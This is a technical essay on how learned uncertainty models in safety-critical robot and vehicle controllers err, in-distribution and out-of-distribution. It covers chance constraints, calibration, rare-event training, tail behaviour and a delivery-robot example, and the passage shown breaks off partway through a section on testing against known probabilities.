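# In-distribution and out-of-distribution error in learned uncertainty models for safety-critical control

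## What a learned uncertainty model does in a controller

A learned uncertainty model is a trained model that outputs probabilities, or a probability distribution, which a controller uses to judge risk. Driverless cars, drones and delivery robots use such models to forecast where nearby people and vehicles will go. A planner uses the forecast to compute the risk of each path the machine could take, and a fixed rule accepts or rejects the path based on that risk. If the probabilities are wrong, the rule can accept dangerous paths even when it works as designed.

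An uncertainty model makes an in-distribution error when it assigns the wrong probabilities in conditions like those it was trained on. It makes an out-of-distribution error when it fails in other conditions, including ones its training data could not have contained. Anyone assessing the system's safety must consider both kinds of error, and can easily gather a lot of evidence about one while learning almost nothing about the other.

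### From a forecast to a decision

*A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma et al., 2022) describes a delivery drone whose software works in four stages. A perception system estimates where the drone is and what surrounds it, a prediction module infers what other agents will do, a planner chooses a course, and low-level controllers drive the propellers. The paper's other example is a household robot arm in which a single network turns observations directly into actions. With such a design, a safety assessor may have no explicit collision probability to inspect.

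When a controller has a prediction module, the module's output resembles the forecasts in *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell, 2026), which compared several networks that predict how pedestrians move. Each network takes 3.2 seconds of a person's movement as input and forecasts the next 4.8 seconds in twelve steps. For each step, it outputs a two-dimensional Gaussian distribution, which gives the most likely position and the spread around it.

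The planner then has to use those clouds of possible positions to choose a path. *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens, 2026) describes a planner for a small wheeled robot moving among pedestrians. Twenty times a second, it draws 400 random variations on the robot's current plan, each covering the next two seconds. It computes each variation's probability of a collision at each of 40 moments and discards any variation whose risk exceeds the limit. It averages the rest, giving more weight to those that score better on the planner's objective, and executes only the first command of the result before repeating the cycle.

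The rule that throws paths out is a chance constraint: the controller may act only if the predicted probability of harm is below a set limit. Abraham Charnes and William Cooper brought the idea into mathematical optimisation in 1959. Blackmore, Ono and Williams, in *Chance-Constrained Optimal Path Planning With Obstacles*, applied it to vehicles that must steer around obstacles without knowing exactly where they themselves are. For a whole path among moving people, de Groot, Ferranti and colleagues (2023), in *Scenario-Based Motion Planning with Bounded Probability of Collision*, write a constraint that, for a round robot, comes to this:

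$$\mathbb{P}\big[\,\lVert p_k-\delta_{k,j}\rVert \ge r \ \text{ for every step } k \text{ and every person } j\,\big]\ \ge\ 1-\varepsilon$$

Here $p_k$ is the robot's planned position at step $k$, $\delta_{k,j}$ is the uncertain position of person $j$ at that step, $r$ is the distance below which the two collide, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest collision probability the designer will accept for the path. The robot must complete the whole path without colliding with anyone with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$.

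Many planners apply the limit to each step separately, which is easier to compute but doesn't hold the whole path to that limit. If a planner keeps the risk at each of 40 steps under one in a million, this guarantees only that the path's risk is under 40 in a million. Making each step's limit 40 times stricter restores the guarantee for the path but makes the robot overly cautious, because one close pass raises the risk at several neighbouring steps and is counted several times in the sum. De Groot and colleagues note that this sum grows without bound as the steps get finer, whatever the real risk, and that the robot may stop moving altogether. Their method samples complete futures from the forecast and looks for a path that stays clear of them. The number of samples determines how strong the guarantee is. A stated limit is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it applies per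 step, per person or per encounter.

A larger problem is that nobody knows $\mathbb{P}$, the true distribution of where people will walk. The planner uses an estimate $\hat{\mathbb{P}}$ from the prediction model, and de Groot and colleagues say that the guarantee then relates to the estimate. The path can therefore be dangerous even if the mathematics is correct.

Serfling and colleagues show this happening in simulation. They deliberately made both the pedestrian forecasts and the robot's estimate of its own position overconfident, so that the reported spread was much smaller than the real error. In their most crowded corridor, the average predicted collision risk was 0.09% per time step, but the robot was within collision distance of someone in 4.82% of time steps, roughly fifty times the predicted rate. They chose extreme settings to expose the mechanism, so the factor of fifty should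 not be read as typical of deployed robots.

Padding the forecasts with extra uncertainty doesn't always make the controller safer. With inflated pedestrian forecasts and an overconfident position estimate, the robot in that corridor was slow but reached its goal in 95.41% of runs. When the researchers also inflated the uncertainty in the position estimate, success fell to 67.33%, the robot sped up, and the average predicted risk dropped from 1.59% to 0.76%. Serfling and colleagues attribute this to probability dilution, in which spreading a person's possible positions over a wide enough area makes the chance of their being at any particular spot small.

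In the planner that Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues used, the chance constraint amounts to multiplying the forecast density at the robot's position by the area of a collision disc, and forbidding positions where the product exceeds 0.2. With their disc of radius 0.4 metres, the product never reaches 0.2 if the forecast's standard deviation is above about 0.63 metres in every direction, even at the person's most likely position. The constraint then forbids nothing, and only a separate minimum-distance rule keeps the robot away from the person. Neither a narrow nor a wide forecast is safe in itself, so the planner needs probabilities that match how often the outcomes occur.

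### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019), in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the plain version: if a model assigns an event a probability of 0.8, the event should occur about 80% of the time. For a model that looks at a situation $X$ and outputs a collision probability $\hat p(X)$, with $Y=1$ if a collision follows, the condition is

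$$\Pr\big(Y=1 \mid \hat p(X)=p\big)=p \quad\text{for every } p.$$

A single crossing cannot confirm or refute this, because it either ends in a collision or does not, and calibration is a property of a model over a population of cases.

Calibration alone does not make a model useful to a chance constraint. If one crossing in 100,000 ends badly, a model that outputs 0.00001 for every crossing is perfectly calibrated, even though it gives an empty street the same risk as one with a child running across it. With this model, the robot would always cross or never cross, depending on whether the constraint's limit is above or below 0.00001. Malik and colleagues therefore also ask for sharpness, meaning probabilities as close to 0 or 1 as the facts allow.

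Averages can also hide errors that cancel out, such as when a model overstates the risk by day and understates it at dusk. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) gives an example of a forecast that matches the observations in aggregate but fails for particular inputs, and therefore proposes testing calibration within subgroups.

Malik and colleagues prove that any expected value computed with a calibrated model equals the true expected value. For example, an operator could add up the model's stated collision risks to get the correct expected number of collisions for a fleet in a year. The proof takes the average over the same distribution of cases for which the model is calibrated, so it no longer applies if the robot moves somewhere else or the street changes.

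### Randomness and ignorance

A forecast can be uncertain because the world is partly random, which is called aleatoric uncertainty, or because the model lacks information, which is called epistemic uncertainty. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (Marques and Berenson, 2026) gives wind gusts and uneven terrain as sources of aleatoric uncertainty for a robot. Its example of epistemic uncertainty is a model of a car's motion tuned on ordinary roads and then used on ice.

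If a person standing at a kerb will step out with probability 0.03, a perfect model outputs 0.03, but whether the person will step out now remains uncertain. This remaining uncertainty is aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about whether 0.03 is the right probability. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, makes the same distinction, in that someone who knew the exact probability of each outcome for a given input would have no epistemic uncertainty about it, however random the outcome. The planner's risk figure combines both kinds of uncertainty into one number.

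The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the model of analysis. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which counts as random until someone measures the coin's motion precisely enough to predict it. Similarly, a camera that could see which way a person at the kerb is looking would let the model learn some of what had seemed random. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) goes further and treats the whole scheme as contradictory.

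For safety work the most useful criticism concerns a common textbook definition, on which epistemic uncertainty is whatever more data would remove. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that this clashes with the way researchers measure it. The standard measure splits the total uncertainty about an outcome $Y$, given data $D$, into two terms (each averaged over possible datasets):

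$$H(Y\mid D)=H(Y\mid J,D)+I(J;Y\mid D)$$

$J$ is some hidden fact about the world. The term $H(Y\mid J,D)$ is the uncertainty about $Y$ that would remain if we knew $J$, and counts as aleatoric. The term $I(J;Y\mid D)$ is the uncertainty that knowing $J$ would remove, and counts as epistemic.

Young then imagines two places, A and B. All the training data come from A, where every outcome is a fair coin flip unrelated to $J$. At B the outcome equals $J$, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The data from A carry no information about $J$, so the prediction at B stays at even odds however many training examples there are. This is one bit of uncertainty, all of it epistemic by the standard measure, and one observation at B removes it. Young concludes that there are three kinds of uncertainty: aleatoric, epistemic that more of the same data would reduce, and epistemic that only data from a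 different source would reduce.

The result also matters in practice when the training data contain a few examples from B. In a noisy version of the construction, where a fraction $\eta$ of the examples come from B, more data eventually helps, but $n$ examples barely help until $\eta$ reaches roughly $1/n$. For example, a million recorded encounters provide almost no information about an event that occurs once in ten million encounters.

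### What counts as out-of-distribution

According to Sinha and colleagues, out-of-distribution data has no generally agreed, precise definition. The most useful definition for safety work is based on the process that generates the cases. The training distribution represents everything that shaped the training data, including the streets, the hours, the weather, the sensors, and how someone chose which recordings to keep. A case is in-distribution if it comes from that distribution and out-of-distribution if it comes from a different one. In-distribution error is error in the model's probabilities on cases from the training distribution. Out-of-distribution error is error in its probabilities on cases from any other distribution, including kinds of case that the training process could not have produced.

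A distribution shift is a difference between the training distribution and the one the machine encounters in use. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, give the example of a car trained on San Francisco's roads that then has to drive through a Boston winter. Shifts take several forms. Sinha and colleagues mention a drone whose vision was trained in daylight and that flies at night, which changes the inputs, and a pedestrian detector moved to a country with more pedestrians, which changes how often the correct answer is "pedestrian". Gradual actuator wear is more serious because the same command now produces a different motion, so the relation the model learned no longer holds.

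Other papers define out-of-distribution by the data rather than the process. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (2022) counts an input as out-of-distribution only if it lies outside the support of the training distribution, meaning that the distribution could never generate it. A looser convention counts any input whose density under the training distribution falls below a threshold. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, warn that a density threshold can classify inputs with zero probability as in-distribution.

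The definitions classify some ordinary examples differently. If the training process produces a person crossing the road on stilts once in two million recordings, that person is in-distribution by process and by support, but out-of-distribution by most density thresholds. Valentin raises a harder case, in which a model has seen feature combinations (A, A), (A, B) and (B, A) but never (B, B). For example, it might have seen pedestrians by day and by night, but wheelchair users only by day. On the process definition, a wheelchair user at night is in-distribution if the recording cars drove at night on streets that wheelchair users use, because the process could have recorded one, and out-of-distribution if the cars never did.

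An uncertainty model can be inaccurate even on in-distribution data. Sinha and colleagues point out that a model can do badly on rare inputs even when the training and test distributions are identical, because a finite dataset contains too few of them. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues measured calibration error in pedestrian forecasts as the gap between the share of true positions that fell inside a predicted region and the region's stated confidence level, averaged over a hundred levels. For one network with its standard training, the gap was 0.109, or about eleven percentage points, when training and test data came from the same scene, and 0.196 when the network was trained on three scenes and tested on a fourth. A training loss that they designed for calibration roughly halved the same-scene gap, to 0.056, but reduced the new-scene gap only to 0.152.

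Distribution shifts can have much worse effects. Marques and Berenson simulated a robot and used a fixed motion model to compute regions that were meant to contain its next state 90% of the time. The regions met that target almost exactly on the surface the model described, but they contained the next state only 6.4% of the time on a slippery surface that amplified the robot's movements by 30%.

### The delivery robot

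An invented example illustrates the difference numerically. A company runs a fleet of delivery robots on city pavements. In each encounter, a robot meets people whose path crosses its own and decides whether to cross in front of them or wait. An encounter is a conflict if the robot hits someone or forces them to dodge. The target is at most $10^{-6}$ conflicts per encounter, standing in for whatever a regulator might require, and the company uses the same figure as the limit in the chance constraint. The fleet has $10^7$ encounters a year, so the target allows ten conflicts in that time.

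Suppose the model outputs a risk of $10^{-6}$ for these encounters and the true risk is $10^{-5}$. Every crossing satisfies the constraint, but the fleet has 100 conflicts a year instead of 10. This is in-distribution error, because the people, streets and sensors are all of the kind the model learned from. The model is off by only nine parts in a million, which would be too small to notice in any ordinary measure of accuracy. The error can arise simply because the training data contains so few examples of events this rare.

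Now suppose the same robot meets a kind of vehicle that appears nowhere in its data, such as a low driverless street-sweeper that went on sale after the last recording. The sweeper pauses for a few seconds at a time and then swings round. The model predicts with high confidence that the sweeper will stand still, the planner computes a risk far below $10^{-6}$, and the robot crosses in front of it. This is out-of-distribution error. The process that generated the training data could not have produced the sweeper, and the records contain no frequency to compare the forecast with.

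Something similar has happened on real roads. Waymo (2024) reports that two of its driverless cars hit the same towed pickup truck a few minutes apart. Neither carried a passenger, and nobody was hurt. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013*, from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes the trigger as a towed vehicle that sat at a persistent angle and did not follow directly behind the tow truck, so the software could mispredict its path. Whether this counts as out-of-distribution depends on whether Waymo's data collection could have captured such a tow. Either way, both cars made the same mistake, and cars that share a model can be expected to share its errors.

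The two robot cases need different evidence because ordinary operation provides data on only one of them. Counting familiar encounters will expose the tenfold error, since in a month the fleet should see about eight conflicts where the stated risk implies fewer than one, and the same records can help correct the figure. Another ten million such encounters would provide no information about the sweeper. For that case, the model is in the same position as Young's predictor with data only from place A. A few observations of the sweeper might settle the matter, but nobody knows to collect them until someone has thought of a sweeper or a robot has met one. Because counting can't establish safety there, a safety case has to show how thoroughly the developers looked for things missing from the data, and that a robot facing something they missed will detect it in time and do something harmless.

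## Why small probabilities come out wrong on familiar data

Standard training methods can produce an error like the delivery robot's, with a stated risk of $10^{-6}$ and a true risk of $10^{-5}$, even without a bug or a badly collected dataset. They can distort small probabilities in several ways, some of which make them too low and others too high.

### Too few events

Suppose the company trains the model on 100,000 recorded encounters. At a true rate of $10^{-5}$, such a dataset contains one conflict on average. If the company estimated the risk by dividing conflicts by encounters, it would get zero with probability 0.37, the true rate with probability 0.37, and at least double the true rate with probability 0.26. Reducing the standard error to 10% of the true rate takes about 100 conflicts, or a full year of the fleet's encounters.

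Training a model is harder than counting events, because the model has to learn how the risk varies with what the robot observes. *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* (2020) proves that uneventful encounters help very little with this in logistic regression, a simple model that converts a weighted sum of input features into a probability. The amount of information in the data depends on the number of events and hardly at all on the total number of records, so discarding most of the non-events may not reduce accuracy. *Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data* (2021) extends the result to nonlinear models. The error in the fitted parameters shrinks in proportion to $N_1^{-1/2}$, where $N_1$ is the number of events, instead of the usual $N^{-1/2}$ for $N$ records, so the company needs four times as many conflicts to halve the error. Both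 results are large-sample theory for a model of the right form, so they understate the difficulty of learning from a dataset with a single conflict.

*Optimal Subsampling for Large Sample Logistic Regression* (2017) reports a simulation with two events in a million records. The researchers refitted a logistic regression to 1,000 random resamples of the data and could not find a best fit for 110 of them. A resample can easily miss both events. Lowering the predicted probability then always improves the fit, so the estimate keeps falling towards zero without settling.

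In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2024) describe the general problem that safety-critical events are so rare, and depend on so many variables, that most driving data contain very little information about them. At each step of training a neural network, the training program takes a batch of examples, works out how to change the network's parameters to do better on each one, and applies the average change. Liu and Feng suppose that only a fraction $\rho$ of the examples are safety-critical and that the changes from all the others cancel out on average, so the others add only noise. Under a further assumption about the size of the changes, the variance of the average is at least $1/\rho$ times what it would be if only the critical examples contributed, which is a factor of at least a million for one-in-a-million events.

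The assumption about cancelling doesn't hold for a model that outputs the probability of a conflict, because the uneventful encounters keep that probability low, but the noise remains. Suppose the true risk is $10^{-5}$, the model currently states $10^{-6}$, and each batch has 1,000 encounters. About 99 batches in 100 contain no conflict, and each lowers the stated risk slightly. The remaining batch contains a conflict and pushes the stated risk up about a thousand times as hard. The average push is upwards, as it should be, but it comes entirely from a few large steps, and a training run that happens to include none of them will only lower the stated risk.

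Liu and Feng point out that the problem gets worse as a system gets safer, because a safer system produces fewer critical events to learn from. They report that techniques for unbalanced data usually cope with ratios of up to about 1,000 to one between common and rare classes, whereas the ratios in safety-critical perception often exceed a million to one. An earlier version of their paper, Liu and Feng (2022), *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, puts the crash rate of average American drivers at about $1.9\times10^{-6}$ per mile. It also argues that training data should include near-misses as well as crashes, because the learner needs examples of both outcomes.

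### A tenfold error costs almost nothing in training

More data would help with all of this, but the usual training objective is also very insensitive to errors in small probabilities. Most developers train probability models with the log loss, also called cross-entropy. If the model gave probability $q$ to the outcome that occurred, its loss on that example is $-\ln q$. The log loss is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the predicted probabilities are the true ones. Minimising it would therefore produce the true probabilities, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model.

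Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, measure the cost of a wrong forecast as its expected score minus the expected score of the true distribution. For an event with true probability $p$ and stated probability $q$, the cost in log loss is

$$p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

When both probabilities are small, $\ln(1-p)\approx -p$ and $\ln(1-q)\approx -q$, so the second term is close to $q-p$. The cost is then approximately

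$$p\left[\ln\frac{p}{q}-1+\frac{q}{p}\right].$$

For the delivery robot, $p=10^{-5}$ and $q=10^{-6}$, so the bracket equals $2.303-1+0.1=1.403$. Understating the risk tenfold therefore raises the expected log loss by only $1.4\times10^{-5}$ nats per encounter. A nat is the unit of log loss when using natural logarithms.

For comparison, suppose the same model also predicts whether each person will slow down, and half of them do. Predicting 0.49 instead of 0.50 adds $2.0\times10^{-4}$ nats to the average loss, about 14 times as much as the tenfold error in the conflict risk. Correcting the one-point error therefore reduces the loss far more, both for a program that minimises the total loss and for a developer who compares two models by their average loss.

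The log loss also penalises overstating a small risk more than understating it by the same factor. Overstating the risk tenfold, at $10^{-4}$, adds $6.7\times10^{-5}$ nats to the expected loss, nearly five times as much as understating it tenfold. If one model's estimate is ten times too low and another's is ten times too high, the first will have the lower expected log loss, even though it is more dangerous in a chance constraint. The Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, is even less sensitive to such errors. A wrong probability raises its expected value by $(p-q)^2$, or $8.1\times10^{-11}$ for the robot's tenfold error. Stating 0.49 instead of 0.50 raises it by more than a million times as much.

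Understating the risk tenfold lowers the log-likelihood of the whole training set of 100,000 encounters by 1.4 nats on average. This signal is weak, and in the 37% of datasets with no conflict it has the wrong sign, because a stated risk of $10^{-6}$ makes the data about 2.5 times as likely as the true risk of $10^{-5}$ does. A stated risk of zero fits those datasets better still.

Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove that under any proper scoring rule, a forecast can have the wrong tail and still have an expected score arbitrarily close to the best possible, provided the expected scores are finite. Let $G$ be the true distribution of some quantity, such as how far a person strays from the predicted path. The forecast $F$ can have a heavier tail than $G$, which usually means that the probability of exceeding a given distance under $G$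 becomes negligible compared with the probability under $F$ as the distance grows.

The proof mixes the two distributions, taking a share $\lambda$ of $F$ and the rest from $G$. Write $F_\lambda$ for the mixture and $S(A,B)$ for the expected score of forecast $A$ when outcomes follow $B$, with lower scores better. For any proper scoring rule,

$$\big|S(F_\lambda,G)-S(G,G)\big|\ \le\ \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\,\big[S(G,F)-S(F,F)\big].$$

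The right-hand side goes to zero as $\lambda$ does, so a small enough share of $F$ barely affects the score. But for any $\lambda$ above zero, the heavy-tailed part of the mixture dominates far enough into the tail.

A safety assessor has more reason to worry about the opposite situation, in which a small share $\lambda$ of real cases are heavy-tailed and the forecast leaves them out. A similar calculation shows that the omission raises the average loss by at most $\lambda$ times the extra loss from using the light-tailed forecast on those cases alone. If the cases are rare enough, the assessor can't detect the omission from the average score.

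Chance constraints can still be checked despite the theorem, because it concerns the limit and a chance constraint usually involves one fixed threshold. Whether a person comes within collision distance of the robot is a yes-or-no event, and a strictly proper score for that event is still best at the true probability. In the mixture above, the probability of crossing any fixed threshold differs from the truth by at most $\lambda$. Brehmer and Strokorb note that practical targets such as a high quantile are less extreme than the limiting tail and easier to score. Their result matters most when an engineer extrapolates beyond the recorded data. For instance, an engineer might fit a curve to near-misses and read off the probability of something much worse, but a good average score is no evidence that the curve has the right shape beyond the data.

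### The model's form can fix the tail

When developers choose the kind of distribution a model outputs, they often also fix how quickly its tail probabilities fall. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues compared pedestrian forecasters that output a Gaussian for each future step. A Student-t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom and the same variance is also bell-shaped, and both distributions put about 95% of their probability within two standard deviations of the mean. The table gives each distribution's probability of landing beyond a given distance on one side of the mean.

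| Standard deviations from the mean | Gaussian | Student-t, 4 degrees of freedom | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2.3\times10^{-2}$ | $2.4\times10^{-2}$ | 1.04 |
| 3 | $1.3\times10^{-3}$ | $6.6\times10^{-3}$ | 4.9 |
| 4 | $3.2\times10^{-5}$ | $2.4\times10^{-3}$ | 76 |
| 5 | $2.9\times10^{-7}$ | $1.1\times10^{-3}$ | about 3,700 |

Suppose the forecast of a person's sideways position has a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, and the robot would hit them only if they strayed a metre or more towards it. Under the Gaussian, the risk is $2.9\times10^{-7}$, which is below a limit of $10^{-6}$, so the robot may pass. If people's real positions follow the Student-t, the risk is $1.1\times10^{-3}$, about a thousand times the limit. A test of whether 95% of positions fall inside the model's 95% region would show almost no error.

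More data doesn't fix this error. With unlimited data, a developer who fits a Gaussian to Student-t data by log loss gets the correct mean and variance, but still gets a probability of $2.9\times10^{-7}$ for exceeding five standard deviations on one side. The training set contains plenty of evidence against the model. Among 100,000 positions, about 100 would lie beyond five standard deviations on that side, while the Gaussian predicts 0.03. But a Gaussian has no parameter for the weight of its tail, so it can accommodate those cases only by widening the whole distribution.

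Heavy tails can arise when a model can't tell apart situations with different amounts of uncertainty. Two pedestrians might have walked identically for the past three seconds, although one is strolling home and the other is about to run for a bus. If each one's future position is Gaussian but with a different spread, the combined distribution has heavier tails than a single Gaussian with the same variance. A Student-t distribution is also an average over Gaussians, with variances that follow a particular distribution.

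Developers can use more flexible models, but many of those also limit how heavy the tails can be. A common design draws random noise, usually Gaussian, and passes it through a learned function that turns it into a sample, such as one possible future path. Jaini, Kobyzev and colleagues (2019), in *Tails of Lipschitz Triangular Flows*, prove that if the noise is light-tailed and the function is Lipschitz, the samples are light-tailed too. They call a quantity $X$ heavy-tailed if $\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda X}]$ is infinite for every $\lambda>0$, and light-tailed otherwise. A function is Lipschitz if, for some constant $L$, moving the input by any distance moves the output by at most $L$ times that distance. An output at distance $t$ from the function's value at zero therefore requires a noise value at least $t/L$ from zero, so the output's tail can be no heavier than the noise's tail stretched by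 a factor of $L$.

Pachebat (2026) notes in *Tail Annealing for Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching* that networks built from linear layers and the standard activation functions are Lipschitz, so the theorem covers most generative models in practical use. Jaini and colleagues tested it on Real-NVP, a model that turns noise into data through a chain of invertible steps. On their measure of tail weight, where larger means heavier, the noise and the trained model's output both scored 0.15, while the target distribution scored 0.81.

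The theorem doesn't stop a Lipschitz network from exactly matching the distribution of a bounded quantity, because every bounded quantity is light-tailed. A robot predicting a pedestrian's position five seconds ahead is in this situation, because the pedestrian can cover only so much ground in that time. The theorem applies in full to quantities with no upper bound, such as closing speed divided by gap, a measure of urgency that grows without limit as the gap shrinks to zero. For those, a developer can switch to heavy-tailed noise, among other remedies.

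The Gaussian forecast can still be wrong in the tails even if the range of movement is bounded. If the standard deviation is 0.2 metres and a person can lurch two metres sideways, the range extends to ten standard deviations, and the true distribution could follow the Student-t for most of it.

It doesn't make the flexible models accurate either. Engel, Lee and Stillman (2026), in *Financial Tail Risk Beyond Lipschitz Continuity via Semi-Discrete Optimal Transport*, acknowledge that the Lipschitz limit describes behavior at infinity and has little effect at the quantiles where people measure risk. In practice, the difficulty depends on how much the function has to stretch the noise. To match the Student-t in the table at five standard deviations, it has to send a noise value of 3.07 to 5, which is easy. To match it at a probability of $10^{-6}$, it has to send 4.75 to about 29. Between those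 two points it must rise by roughly 15 units for each unit of noise, but only about one noise sample in a thousand reaches that region, so there are very few training examples for learning the slope. Engel and colleagues found this kind of problem when they trained several generators on simulated financial returns with increasingly heavy tails. Every learned generator either compressed or inflated the tails, and the inflated tails varied widely from one training run to the next.

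### Training habits that distort small probabilities

*Deep Probability Estimation* (Liu, Kaku and colleagues, 2021) studies networks that have to learn probabilities from outcomes recorded only as 0 or 1. A network with enough parameters can bring its training loss almost to zero by memorising the outcomes, including the luck in them, without learning the risk. It gives a probability near 0 to every encounter that ended safely and near 1 to every encounter that ended in a conflict. In the experiments, the networks' probabilities were well calibrated early in training and later collapsed towards 0 or 1. Liu and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in logistic regression when the number of input features is large enough relative to the number of examples. When nearly all the recorded outcomes are 0, a network that has memorised them will tend to put the risk of most new encounters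 near zero too.

Developers usually guard against this with early stopping, in which they hold back some validation data and keep the version of the network with the lowest loss on it. Liu and colleagues found that this gave relatively good calibration. It offers much less protection for a risk of $10^{-5}$, because the validation loss is as insensitive as the training loss. If the stated risk falls to a tenth of the true one, the validation loss rises by only $1.4\times10^{-5}$ nats per encounter, which a slight improvement on any common outcome will offset.

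Liu and colleagues also compared methods on photographs of faces, where they knew the true probabilities because they had given each person an invented risk of disease based on age. In a version modelled on vehicle collisions, the risk was the person's age divided by 250. Early stopping gave a mean squared error of 0.0040 against the true probabilities, and most of the calibration methods they tried barely improved on it. Focal loss, which reduces the weight of examples that the network already predicts confidently, raised the error to 0.0127, and a penalty on confident predictions raised it to 0.0117. Both methods push predicted probabilities away from 0 and 1, and the true probabilities in this version were close to 0.

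Focal loss and the confidence penalty also did badly on real dashcam videos, where the task was to predict a collision within the next two seconds. Their average calibration gaps were 9.1 and 14.5 percentage points, compared with 4.4 for early stopping. None of these tests covers risks as low as the delivery robot's. A 50-year-old in the face dataset has a risk of 0.2, and even a gap of 4.4 percentage points is more than 4,000 times the robot's true risk. But the tests do show that a method designed to reduce overconfidence can make low probabilities less accurate.

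Label smoothing is another such method, and one can calculate its effect exactly. In place of a target of 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the rest, the developer trains on

$$\tilde p_k=(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbb{1}[k=\text{observed outcome}]+\frac{\varepsilon}{K},$$

where $K$ is the number of possible outcomes and $\varepsilon$ sets the amount of smoothing. *probly* (2026), a paper on uncertainty-aware machine learning, uses the common value $\varepsilon=0.1$ in its benchmark. If an outcome has true probability $p$, the prediction that minimises the smoothed loss is $(1-\varepsilon)p+\varepsilon/K$, which can never be below $\varepsilon/K$.

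With two outcomes, conflict and no conflict, that floor is 0.05. The best possible network would then output 0.050009 for a crossing with a true risk of $10^{-5}$ and 0.05 for an empty street. Both are about 50,000 times the robot's limit, so it would never cross. The developer could subtract the floor and rescale, but an error of 0.0001 in the network's output would then become an error of about ten times the true risk. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) explains that the technique is appealing because it makes a model less confident on all samples. This can improve average calibration when a model is overconfident about common outcomes, but it destroys the information in any probability well below the floor.

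Rebalancing the data can inflate small probabilities even more. If one encounter in 100,000 is a conflict, a developer may duplicate conflicts or discard uneventful encounters until the two are equally common in the training set. This multiplies the odds of a conflict by about 100,000 in every kind of encounter. A model that fits the rebalanced data perfectly outputs 0.5 where the true risk is $10^{-5}$, and about 0.01 where it is $10^{-7}$. Dividing the predicted odds by the same factor restores the original scale, but the developer must know the factor and remember to apply it.

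*The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* examined what happens without that step, using logistic regression for clinical predictions. The rebalanced models strongly and systematically overestimated the probability of the rarer outcome, more so when it was rarer. They were no better at telling high-risk patients from low-risk ones. Resampling may help more complex models in some cases. *Development of a Machine Learning-Based Predictive Model and Clinically Oriented Web Application*, a 2026 study of deaths after heart surgery, cites work in which it sometimes improved how machine-learning models ranked patients but often left the probabilities too high. *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* shows that copying the rare cases can also make the fitted parameters less accurate.

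Memorised outcomes and Gaussian tails tend to make small probabilities too low, while label smoothing and uncorrected rebalancing make them too high. In a pipeline that combines several of these, the errors could even happen to cancel on average. An assessor therefore can't assume that a trained model understates rare risks.

### Good averages can hide bad groups

Errors that cancel out in the average can be very large for a small group of encounters. Suppose the robot's model assigns every encounter a conflict probability of $10^{-5}$, and that this is exactly the true average. In one encounter in a hundred, the person moves in an unusual way, for example on crutches, and the true risk is $5\times10^{-4}$. In the rest it is about $5\times10^{-6}$. The model understates the risk to the unusual group by a factor of 50, and that group accounts for half of all conflicts. A training set of 100,000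 encounters would contain 1,000 from this group, with an average of half a conflict among them.

In *Beyond Confidence*, Yuksekgonul, Zhang and colleagues looked for this pattern in classifiers. They call an input atypical if the training data represent it poorly, and stress that such inputs can still be in-distribution. They estimated atypicality by fitting a Gaussian to each class's values in the network's second-to-last layer and checking how well the input fitted the class it matched best. They then compared inputs on which the network was equally confident.

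When an image classifier's confidence was between 0.66 and 0.94, the gap between confidence and accuracy was 4 percentage points among the most typical fifth of images and 35 points among the least typical fifth. Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran this test on a mix of ordinary photographs and images from ImageNet-R, a collection that includes toys and origami, so the error was not purely in-distribution. But calibration also worsened steadily with atypicality when they used only ordinary ImageNet photographs, and in tests on a language model that classified film reviews.

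They also prove that the effect can occur without any distribution shift, using logistic regression with Gaussian inputs and a model of exactly the right form. If the true effects are weak enough and the number of features is proportional to the number of examples, the fitted model is overconfident, and more so for inputs further from the centre of the data. The overconfidence grows as the training set shrinks. Intuitively, the fitted coefficients always contain some error, and the model multiplies that error by the size of the input.

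These results concern a classifier's confidence in its top answer, not the probability of a rare event, but the two are connected. When a model is overconfident that an unusual person will behave in the usual way, it gives too little probability to everything else that person might do. For example, if it is 99% sure that such a person will wait, but such people wait only 90% of the time, it gives the alternatives a total probability of 0.01 instead of 0.10. A planner that looks for low-risk paths may then choose the ones where the model underestimates the risk.

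### A test against known probabilities

Researchers can't check a model's risk estimate against the true risk on real streets. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) avoided the equivalent problem in language modeling by using a model whose exact probabilities could be computed. In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, they trained a language model on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its probabilities as the true ones. They drew a million sentences from it, trained new language models on them, and compared the new models' probabilities with the true ones for 500,000 fresh sentences. Because the training and test sentences came from the same source, any error was in-distribution.

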